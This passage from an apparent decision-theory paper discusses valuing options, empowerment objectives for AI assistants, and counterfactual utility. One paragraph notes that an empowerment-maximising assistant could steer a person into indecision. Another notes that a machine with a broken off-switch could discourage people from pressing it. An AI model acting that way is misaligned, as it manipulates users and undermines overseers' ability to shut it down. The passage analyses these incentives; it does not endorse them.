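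The theorem supports using effective empowerment as a stand-in only on average over goals. Myers and colleagues note that a family with a new child has fewer holidays to choose from, and warn that an assistant shouldn't discourage people from having children for that reason.

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to programming. They trained an assistant to complete code for as long as a language model could predict the programmer's next words well enough, and then stop. In their simulated tests, the whole completion had to be about 80% likely. In a study with 18 programmers and a looser threshold, 78% said they would enjoy this assistant more than an untrained one, whose suggestions were about twice as long on average. Ellis and colleagues describe empowerment as a proxy for the person's reward. Their assistant leaves decisions to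 the programmer only where it can't predict them, as we would expect if autonomy had only instrumental value.

### How the measures behave at certainty

The table gives the gain under each of these objectives from leaving both trains open instead of booking the first, ignoring delays and mistakes. For effective empowerment, p is how often the traveller actually takes the first train. The last three columns are in bits.

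| p | Chance of avoiding the wrong train | Empowerment, or power without beliefs | Effective empowerment | Power weighted by beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.74 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.15 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Empowerment stays at 1 bit, as does Heitzig and Potham's power, because neither depends on which train she wants. An assistant that maximises either measure therefore leaves the choice open even when it is certain which train she wants. Its designers may have chosen the measure only because they expected the assistant to be uncertain. Leaving the choice open can then be instrumental for the designers and terminal for the assistant, as with the robot that has to be able to return.

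Effective empowerment falls to zero when the traveller always takes the first train, just as it would if the second didn't exist. An assistant that maximised effective empowerment could raise it by steering her towards situations where she is undecided.

The last column follows a suggestion by Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, to weight each goal by the probability that the person has it and update these probabilities as the robot learns. Leaving both trains open then scores log₂ 1 = 0 and booking the first scores log₂ p, so leaving both open gains −log₂ p. They say that changing the rate of learning would "interpolate between a purely empowering agent and a pure assistant". In the train example, a robot that became certain which train she wanted would no longer have a reason to let her choose.

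### When other people affect the menu

A person's options also depend on what others do. In Sher's example, neighbours share a bicycle, and someone else is using it a third of the time. So a resident who wants to ride somewhere gets there with probability ⅔ and otherwise stays at home. If the neighbours start using the bicycle less, her options improve even though the rules haven't changed.

In *Power and freedom in mechanisms*, Basteck and Lojkine (2026) define a person's menu as the outcomes she could bring about by reporting different preferences while everyone else's reports stay the same. In a yes-or-no vote, her menu contains both outcomes if her vote is decisive and one outcome otherwise. They call her influence over what matters to her "freedom" and her influence over what matters to others "power over others".

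Suppose the first train has one seat left, the second has plenty, and Anna chooses before Ben. If Anna takes the second train, Ben can choose either, but if she takes the first, he can only take the second. Anna therefore has both the freedom to choose her own train and power over Ben's options.

Basteck and Lojkine give the example of a benevolent master's slave, who can be well off without any freedom. But they prove that freedom and welfare are linked under rules where nobody gains by misreporting preferences, as long as any outcome could turn out to be a person's favourite. One set of such rules gives her at least as good an outcome as another, whatever anyone's preferences, exactly when her menu under the first always includes her menu under the second. An assistant that has to pick the rules before learning anyone's preferences therefore has a purely instrumental reason to choose larger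 menus where it can. Once it knows that Ben wants the second train, it can put him on that train without offering him a choice.

Giving one person more options can leave someone else with fewer. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, give the example of an assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager, which makes it harder for her colleagues to meet. They trained assistants to help one user in simulated grids and measured a bystander's effective empowerment, which fell in 27% to 96% of the grids, depending on the conditions. Heitzig and Potham's 2025 objective limits such trades. An assistant following it never takes away one person's last choice between two options to give more choice to someone who already has such a choice.

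### Moving the two assistants to a new model

Suppose an assistant is sure that Ben wants the second train. It values his having a real choice at 0.1, and asking him lowers its utility by 0.05. It believes the first train still has a seat, so it plans to ask, which is worth 1 + 0.1 − 0.05 = 1.05, compared with 1 for booking without asking. Then it learns that Anna has already taken the last seat on the first train.

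If the assistant's record covers only Ben's journey, the trace "asked Ben, he chose the second train, he travelled on it" is the same in both models. Trace-level translation therefore copies the 1.05, and the assistant still asks. By its own standards, asking is now worth only 0.95 because Ben has no real choice, so it should book without asking. The translation loses the value the assistant places on Ben's autonomy because the missing fact is about Anna, who doesn't appear in his trace.

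An assistant loses nothing by valuing the choice only instrumentally, provided its traces record which train the traveller wanted as well as which one she took. Suppose it thinks she wants the first train with probability 0.6, and then learns that the booking site ignores her answer and always books the first. Its utilities remain 1 for the right train and 0 for the wrong one, but it calculates that asking now gets her the right train only 60% of the time. Booking the first train without asking does equally well and saves the bother, so it stops asking. If the traces recorded only the train she took, the assistant would have the same problem as the diner whose traces recorded only the dish.

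An assistant whose only objective is someone's empowerment or power needs more care when its model changes, even if its designers meant this objective as a stand-in for her goals. It has no estimate of those goals to use in recalculating what her options are worth. If it copies its old utilities by trace, it may keep clearing a path for her after learning that the path leads nowhere. It should instead carry over the formula for empowerment or power and apply it to the new model.

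## Counting the forgone alternatives as part of the outcome

Two women go a day without eating. One has a full kitchen and is fasting, and the other is starving because she has no food. Amartya Sen has used this contrast in several works to point out that fasting is more than going hungry, because a person who fasts chooses not to eat when she could. A record of what each woman ate would not show this difference.

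Suppose the first woman fasts for religious reasons and is certain she won't give in. She values a day of fasting at 10, an ordinary day with meals at 6, and a day of hunger with no food available at 0. The trace "ate nothing all day" then has two utilities, like the trace of Ben's journey on the second train.

A general reply to all such cases is that the trace has two utilities only because the description of the outcome is incomplete. If we describe the outcomes as "ate nothing, with food in the kitchen" and "ate nothing, with no food in the kitchen", each has a single utility, and the woman can maximise expected utility as usual. Suppose her family insists on meals at home, but she could spend the day at a retreat whose kitchen has food with probability 0.7. Going there and eating nothing is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7 to her, so she prefers it to an ordinary day at home. If the probability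 fell to 0.5, she would stay at home, so the food affects her decision even though she will never eat it.

Sen later called the bare result a "culmination outcome". A "comprehensive outcome" also includes how the result came about and what else the person could have chosen. Including the menu doesn't commit anyone to valuing it. In his 1987 lecture, Sen treats the extent of a person's freedom and its importance to her as separate questions. Someone who skips meals only to lose weight might assign the same utility to going without food whether or not she could have eaten.

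### When two outcomes count as different

In *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, Filipović (2024) retells John Broome's example of preferences that look irrational until the outcomes are described more finely. Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome because cities bore him, and he prefers Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home because he thinks it would be cowardly to stay at home when he could be in the mountains.

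With only three outcomes, we would need u(home) > u(Rome) > u(mountains) > u(home), which is impossible. We can fix this by splitting "home" in two:

| Outcome | Utility |
|---|---|
| Home, when the alternative is Rome | 3 |
| Rome | 2 |
| Mountaineering | 1 |
| Home, when the alternative is mountaineering | 0 |

According to Broome, we should split an outcome if and only if the two resulting outcomes differ in a way that could rationally justify preferring one of them. Fasting and starving clearly differ in this way. Two fasts that differ only in which shelf the rice was on presumably don't, so an agent that paid to have the rice moved would be irrational by Broome's standard.

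### A kidney and a coin toss

Broome's rule covers when we may split an outcome, but not why one of the resulting outcomes is worth more than the other. Bradley and Stefánsson (2015), in *Counterfactual Desirability*, try to explain this using the example of a hospital that has one kidney and two patients, Ann and Bob, who need it equally and have an equal right to it. Most people would rather toss a coin than simply give the kidney to one of them. But if the outcomes list only who gets the kidney, the coin toss is worth the average, ½u(Ann) + ½u(Bob), which can't be greater than both u(Ann) and u(Bob).

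Calling one outcome "fair" and the other "unfair" would remove the contradiction, but Bradley and Stefánsson want to know what makes it fair. Their answer is that the patient who died had a chance, meaning that he or she would have received the kidney if the coin had landed the other way. They therefore describe an outcome as a combination of the actual world and the worlds that would have been actual under various suppositions. With some illustrative utilities:

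| What happens | What would have happened on tails | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, Bob gets the kidney | Ann gets it | 10 |
| Heads, Bob gets the kidney | Bob gets it | 8 |

If the same holds with the patients and the sides of the coin swapped, tossing the coin is worth ½ × 10 + ½ × 10 = 10, and giving the kidney to Bob outright is worth 8.

Bradley and Stefánsson then ask what it would take for an agent like this to count as an expected-utility maximiser in the traditional sense, in which the value of a consequence doesn't depend on what would have happened otherwise. The agent needs two assumptions about value:

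- **Separability.** How much it matters what would happen on tails doesn't depend on what would happen on heads.
- **Ethical actualism.** Only what actually happens matters. Once the coin has landed heads, it makes no difference what would have happened on tails.

Separability can hold without ethical actualism, though many economists and philosophers have treated them as one idea. Suppose a friend of Bob's is pleased that he would have got the kidney on tails, even after the coin has landed heads. If this pleases her equally whoever gets the kidney on heads, her values are separable, but she isn't an ethical actualist.

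Separability can also fail for someone who cares only about what happens. Suppose a prize is in one of two boxes and you are about to open the left one. You will be sorry to learn that opening the right one would have won the prize, but only because you can infer that the left one is empty.

Bradley and Stefánsson therefore also need a condition on beliefs, which is that the probability of what would happen if the coin landed tails must not depend on whether it does land tails. Given a standard assumption about counterfactuals, they prove that an agent maximises expected utility in the traditional sense exactly when it meets this condition as well as separability and a form of ethical actualism. They also prove that such an agent must treat what would happen in one case as independent of what would happen in another. Anyone who knows that only one box holds the prize violates that requirement,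 so Bradley and Stefánsson conclude that rationality doesn't require maximising expected utility.

This seems to contradict the reply that a finer description is enough, but the disagreement is mostly about what counts as an outcome. Bradley and Stefánsson give each combination ω of actual and would-have-been worlds a utility u(ω), and the desirability of an act A is

Des(A) = Σ P(ω | A) · u(ω)

This has the same form as the usual expected-utility formula, with ω in place of the outcome o. Someone who tosses the coin for the sake of fairness is still maximising an expectation, but her utility function can't depend only on what actually happens.

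### Roulette and bail

Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, reach a conclusion more favorable to expected utility. They describe an outcome by the decision d and the potential outcomes, which are the results each available decision would have had. With two decisions, a counterfactual utility has the form ũ(d; y₀, y₁), where y₀ is the result of decision 0 and y₁ the result of decision 1. The fasting woman's case fits this form. If decision 0 is not to eat and decision 1 is to try to eat, then ũ(0; hungry, fed) = 10 and ũ(0; hungry, hungry) = 0.

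Their first theorem applies von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem to these larger outcomes. An agent's preferences over lotteries on decisions and potential outcomes satisfy the four standard axioms exactly when the agent maximises the expectation of some ũ. The proof is immediate because the original theorem places no restriction on what an outcome can contain.

Koch and colleagues were responding to the statisticians Gelman and Mikhaeil, who had argued that counterfactual utilities lead to nonsense. In their example, someone has to play Russian roulette and can choose a one-in-six or a one-in-seven chance of death. Suppose she gets 1 if she takes the one-in-six gamble and survives when the other would have killed her, ½ if she takes the one-in-seven gamble and survives when the other would have killed her, and 0 otherwise. If the two gambles are independent:

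- One-in-six gamble: 5/6 × 1/7 × 1 = 5/42
- One-in-seven gamble: 6/7 × 1/6 × ½ = 3/42

She should therefore take the gamble that is more likely to kill her, which is absurd. Koch and colleagues reply that the fault is in this utility function, not in counterfactual utilities generally. They apply the same numbers to a judge who can release an arrestee or impose cash bail. Five in six arrestees would avoid rearrest before trial if released, and six in seven would if given bail. If the potential outcomes are independent, bail prevents a rearrest in 1/7 of cases (about 14%) and causes a rearrest in 5/42 (about 12%). A judge who thinks it twice as bad for the state to cause a rearrest as to fail to prevent one should release the arrestee, which does not sound absurd even though release makes rearrest more likely.

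This result depends on the assumption of independence. Suppose instead that everyone who would stay out of trouble after release would also do so on bail. Bail then causes no rearrests and prevents one in 6/7 − 5/6 = 1/42 of cases, so the same judge should impose it. Court records can't settle which assumption is right, because each arrestee is either released or given bail, and nobody sees what would have happened under the other decision. By contrast, if the fasting woman doesn't eat, she will be hungry whether or not she could have eaten, so she only needs to know how likely it is that she could have, and she can find that out by looking in the kitchen.

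### How a cycle appears

Critics have also argued that counterfactual utilities lead to preferences that go round in a circle. Koch and colleagues show how this happens with three lotteries, each with three equally likely prizes:

- Lottery a: 2, 4 or 9
- Lottery b: 1, 6 or 8
- Lottery c: 3, 5 or 7

Suppose a player chooses between two of three independent lotteries, a, b and c, and gets 1 if her prize beats the one she passed up and 0 otherwise. Lottery a beats b, b beats c, and c beats a, each in five of the nine possible pairs of prizes. She therefore chooses a over b, b over c and c over a.

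These choices form a cycle only if we describe her options by their prizes alone. If we also include the prize she passes up, "a, passing up b" and "a, passing up c" are different outcomes, worth 5/9 and 4/9. The three options she chooses are each worth 5/9, and the three she rejects are each worth 4/9, so there is no cycle.

Koch and colleagues call the move from the fuller description back to prizes a projection, and they distinguish two kinds. When the alternative is whatever else is on the current menu, as it is here, projected preferences can be intransitive. They are sure to be transitive, whatever the lotteries and however these are correlated, only if the utility function has the form

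ũ(d; y₀, y₁) = u(y_d) + h(y₀, y₁)

where y_d is the prize she gets and h stays the same if we swap the two prizes. The forgone prize can then make her better or worse off, but by the same amount whichever lottery she picks, so it never affects her choice between them.

In the other kind of projection, the player compares each lottery with the same full set, even when she chooses from only part of it. Projected preferences are then always transitive. If she scores each lottery by how many of the other two it beats, a, b and c all score 5/9 + 4/9 = 1 on average, so she is indifferent among them. But her preference between two lotteries may depend on a third that isn't on offer.

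### How much to record

The theorem of Koch and colleagues takes the list of potential outcomes as given. An agent that acts over many steps has alternatives at every step, each leading to more, so its designers have to decide how many to write down.

The simplest label for a state is its current menu. Van Glabbeek calls a trace with these menus written in a ready trace. The two vending machines share the trace coin–tea, but their ready traces are different:

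- Open machine: {coin}, coin, {tea, coffee}, tea
- Committed machine: {coin}, coin, {tea}, tea

A customer who likes to choose can give the first a utility of 5 and the second 3. If her old model contains machines of both kinds, she can copy its utilities to outcomes with the same ready traces in her new model, and she will make the right decision when she learns that a machine is committed.

A menu label has to record what a person can do. Sen describes someone who goes hungry because of low wages or unemployment, though nobody has stopped her from looking for better work. Her negative freedom (freedom from interference) may be intact, but she lacks the positive freedom to eat. If the label recorded only that nobody was keeping her from food, it would be the same as the fasting woman's. A list of possessions wouldn't be enough either, because two people can own identical bicycles even if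 only one of them can ride.

Menu labels also omit options more than one step ahead. Suppose a robot is in a cellar, and the door at the top of the stairs may be locked. Its menu is {stay, climb} whether or not the door is locked. If it stays, its ready trace doesn't show whether it could have returned to its start. To express the return instruction, we can label each state with whether the start is reachable from it, or with the probability of getting there, and subtract utility for states with no way back.

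A similar label would suit a designer who wants a machine's off-switch to keep working. She wants pressing the switch to be something that would turn the machine off, and this can be true or false even if nobody presses it. If she instead gave a high utility to "pressed, then off" and to "not pressed, still on", a machine with a broken switch would lose nothing as long as nobody pressed it. It could then do as well by discouraging people from pressing the switch as by having it repaired.

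Recording which outcomes were reachable also leaves out whether the agent could have chosen among them. Suppose a customer has to pull a lever after putting in her coin. On one machine, the lever opens a drawer containing both tea and coffee. On another, it opens either a drawer of tea or a drawer of coffee, and she has no say in which. If she walks away without pulling the lever, she has seen the same menus on both machines, and both drinks were reachable on both, but only the first machine would have let her choose between them.

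We can capture this difference by labelling each state with its bisimulation class, so that two states share a label exactly when they are bisimilar. The label determines the current menu, what is reachable, and the later menus along every path. If the agent cares how likely the paths are, the labels must use probabilistic bisimulation.

| Label on each state | A goal it can express | A difference it can miss |
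|---|---|---|
| None | Getting tea | Whether coffee was available |
| Current menu | Having two drinks to choose from | Whether the door at the top of the stairs is locked |
| Whether the start is reachable | Always being able to return | Whether the lever leads to a choice |
| Bisimulation class | Any goal about branching structure | Differences that no visible label marks |

If the agent observes its labels, its utility again depends only on its history, so the sufficiency argument for planners covers it.

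It seems better to use the coarsest label that covers what the agent cares about, because the finest label makes goals harder to move between models. The finest label is a state's bisimulation class, which changes whenever anything reachable from that state changes. If a town alters its bus routes, every state from which a resident could have caught a bus may get a new class. No old trajectory then has the same labels as the new ones, so there is no utility to copy. We can find the right label by repeating the shared-trace test with labels added until the agent no longer ranks the same labelled trace differently in two models.

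### Comparisons that nobody could face

Putting the menu into the outcome creates some outcomes that make no sense, such as "an apple, picked from a bowl that held only oranges." Savage's theory seems to need preferences over such things, because it treats any assignment of outcomes to states of the world as an act, including those that give the same outcome in every state. An act that always gives "an apple, picked from a bowl of apples" would have to give it even in a state where the bowl holds only oranges.

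The simplest defence is to use a theory that doesn't require preferences over impossible outcomes. Bradley and Stefánsson build on Richard Jeffrey's theory, which removes impossible propositions before defining preferences. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem also needs only lotteries over the outcomes we list, so we can leave out the impossible ones.

In a harder case, each outcome is possible but nobody could ever choose between them. Maurice's utilities imply that he prefers "home, when the alternative is Rome" to mountaineering. He can't face that choice, because once mountaineering is available, Rome is no longer the alternative to staying at home. According to Filipović, the philosopher James Dreier accepts that such preferences can never guide a choice but thinks people can still have them. Maurice can imagine staying at home without cowardice and ask whether he would prefer that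 to mountaineering. Filipović agrees that people can have these preferences, but doubts that rationality requires them to be consistent with the preferences that can guide choices.

Koch and colleagues need similar comparisons, and their mathematics shows what would be lost without them. Suppose we observe an agent's choices only within one fixed situation, where the probabilities of the potential outcomes never change. Even if we know those probabilities, the choices leave its utility function open to any change of the form

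ũ′(d; y) = a · ũ(d; y) + c(y)

where a is positive and c depends on the potential outcomes y but not on the decision d. For the fasting woman, this means that her choices with food in the kitchen can show how she compares fasting with eating, but not how she compares fasting with starving. Adding 100 to both of her utilities when there is food, or subtracting 100, would change nothing she does there. Any value she places on the menu as such could be hidden in c.

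To learn about c, we have to see her choose between situations. Koch and colleagues mention a policymaker who can afford to introduce a policy in only one of two cities, and so has to compare two populations. The woman's decision about the retreat is a smaller example, since it depends on how likely the kitchen is to have food. Her decision is imperfect evidence, because even if the kitchen turns out to be empty, she may see going hungry at a retreat she chose as fasting. We could also ask which retreat she would want someone else to pick for her.

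If the agent is a program with an explicit utility function, that function assigns a number to every labelled trajectory, including any two that the agent will never have to choose between.

### Labels that go out of date

Suppose the woman goes to the retreat, eats nothing, and later learns that the kitchen was empty all day. She still remembers correctly what she saw and did. If "at the retreat" carried the fixed label "food available", she would still value the day at 10. By her own standards it was worth 0, so she needs to revise the label using what she now knows.

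We can write this as a rule. Let M be a model, τ a trajectory in it, and L_M(τ) the same trajectory with labels computed from M. Her utility is then

U_M(τ) = u(L_M(τ))

To move her goal to a new model, she keeps u and the method of computing labels, and recomputes everything else.

A critic could say that this abandons the original reply, which was meant to supply a utility function over trajectories, because U_M changes with the model. Similarly, by Theorem 3, a modal reward has a matching ordinary reward in any single environment, but no one ordinary reward matches it across all environments. The criticism seems right but less damaging than it sounds, because in any one model the woman has an ordinary utility function and maximises its expectation. Other goals also need rules to carry them between models. De Blanc's agent wants to keep a region at a certain temperature, and if its model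 changes from classical atoms to quantum fields, it needs a rule for finding temperature in the new model.

Menus do differ from temperature in one way, because what the woman could have eaten depends on events that never occurred. A complete enough record of what happens in a region would determine its temperature, but determining what she could have eaten from a record of what happened also requires a model.

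Recomputing the labels also avoids a problem that Bradley and Stefánsson raise. They warn against writing counterfactuals directly into the description of a world, because the description might contradict the other worlds in the combination. One world's description might include "Ann would have got the kidney on tails" while the combination pairs that world with a tails world in which Bob gets the kidney. This can't happen if the labels and the alternatives come from the same model.

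They suggest recording how the counterfactual affects people instead. Someone who eats at home when the restaurant would have been better may feel regret, and that regret is part of what actually happens. This works for goals that depend on feelings, which an ordinary trace could record. It doesn't help the fasting woman if she values having been able to eat, whatever she feels about it.

The rule can still be unclear in the new model. Suppose the woman is allergic to peanuts and the retreat's kitchen turns out to be full of them. Her rule refers to food she could eat, and she may never have decided whether that includes food that would make her ill. She has to decide, because neither her old utilities nor an accurate model determines the answer.

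### Whether a fine enough description can excuse anything

If we can always split an outcome by its alternatives, it is hard to see what behaviour could count against expected utility. Filipović imagines an investor called Herb who wants only a high return. Herb prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat, because of odd feelings that depend on which two he is comparing. If he pays €1 for each swap, he can go from Volkswagen to Renault to Fiat and back to Volkswagen, ending with the share he started with and €3 less.

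But we can split "Fiat" into "Fiat, when the alternative is Renault" and "Fiat, when the alternative is Volkswagen", as we split "home" for Maurice. Herb's preferences are then transitive. We could go further and give a utility of 1 to every course of events in which he acts as he actually does, and 0 to all others. Any behaviour maximises some utility function of this kind.

Broome's rule is meant to stop this by requiring a good reason for each split. Filipović thinks the rule is hard to apply. In his variation on the first example, Maurice would feel silly, rather than cowardly, watching a documentary about mountains at home after refusing to go to them. If feeling silly justifies a split, it is unclear why Herb's feelings don't, and if it doesn't, it is unclear why Maurice should ignore something that matters to him. Dreier's imagined comparisons don't exclude Herb either, because Herb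 could have all the hypothetical preferences that consistency requires.

*Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* (2017) argues that standard decision theory already assumes a description that captures everything relevant to the agent, and does not address whether that description is legitimate. Filipović objects that Herb's preferences would still count as rational on this kind of view, because his alternatives are relevant to him. He suggests that we stop splitting outcomes and accept that transitivity is required only in some domains. Herb's preferences would then remain irrational where transitivity is required, but we would need another way to say that fasting and starving are different outcomes.

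The objection is serious for anyone who infers an agent's goals from its behaviour alone, or uses expected utility as a complete test of rationality. It has less force when we know something about the utility function from another source. We learn almost nothing about the fasting woman from the fact that some utility function fits what she does, but we can distinguish her from someone who skips meals to lose weight if we know that her utility function gives 10 to going hungry with food available and 0 to going hungry without it.

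The description can also rule out some patterns of choice again if we fix the labels and the form of the utility function in advance. Suppose an investor chooses between three shares, two at a time, and is never indifferent. There are eight possible patterns of choice, of which six correspond to an order of preference and two are cycles. If a share's utility can depend on which share was forgone, we have six numbers to adjust and can fit all eight patterns. If instead each share has one utility, and the investor adds a fixed bonus for having two shares to choose from, neither cycle is possible, because the bonus is the same whichever share he picks and so can't affect which one he prefers.

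This is a special case of the formula u(y_d) + h(y₀, y₁) from Koch and colleagues. An agent that places the same value on having a menu, whatever it picks from it, won't have cyclic preferences. The cycles come from values like Maurice's, where the alternative makes one particular choice worse. So Herb's behaviour gives us no reason to be suspicious of the simpler kind of terminal option value, though an agent with such values reveals them only when choosing between menus.

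A utility function fitted to one set of choices also makes predictions about others. Koch and colleagues discuss a well-known pair of experiments by Kahneman and Tversky:

| Experiment | Option most people chose | Option most people rejected |
|---|---|---|
| First | $3,000 for certain | An 80% chance of $4,000 |
| Second | A 20% chance of $4,000 | A 25% chance of $3,000 |

If utility depends only on the money received and u(0) = 0, the first result requires u(3,000) > 0.8 × u(4,000) and the second requires the opposite. Koch and colleagues fit both with a utility function that includes regret. If someone receives y when the other option would have paid y′, her utility is

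y + 1 − exp(−λ(y − y′))

With independent lotteries, this function produces both choices when λ is 0.003. But then someone who receives nothing when the other option would have paid $4,000 has a utility of 1 − e¹², or about −163,000. She should be willing to pay around $1,600 to remove a one-in-a-hundred chance of that disappointment. Few people would pay that much, so the function probably doesn't describe most people's preferences, even though it fits both experiments.
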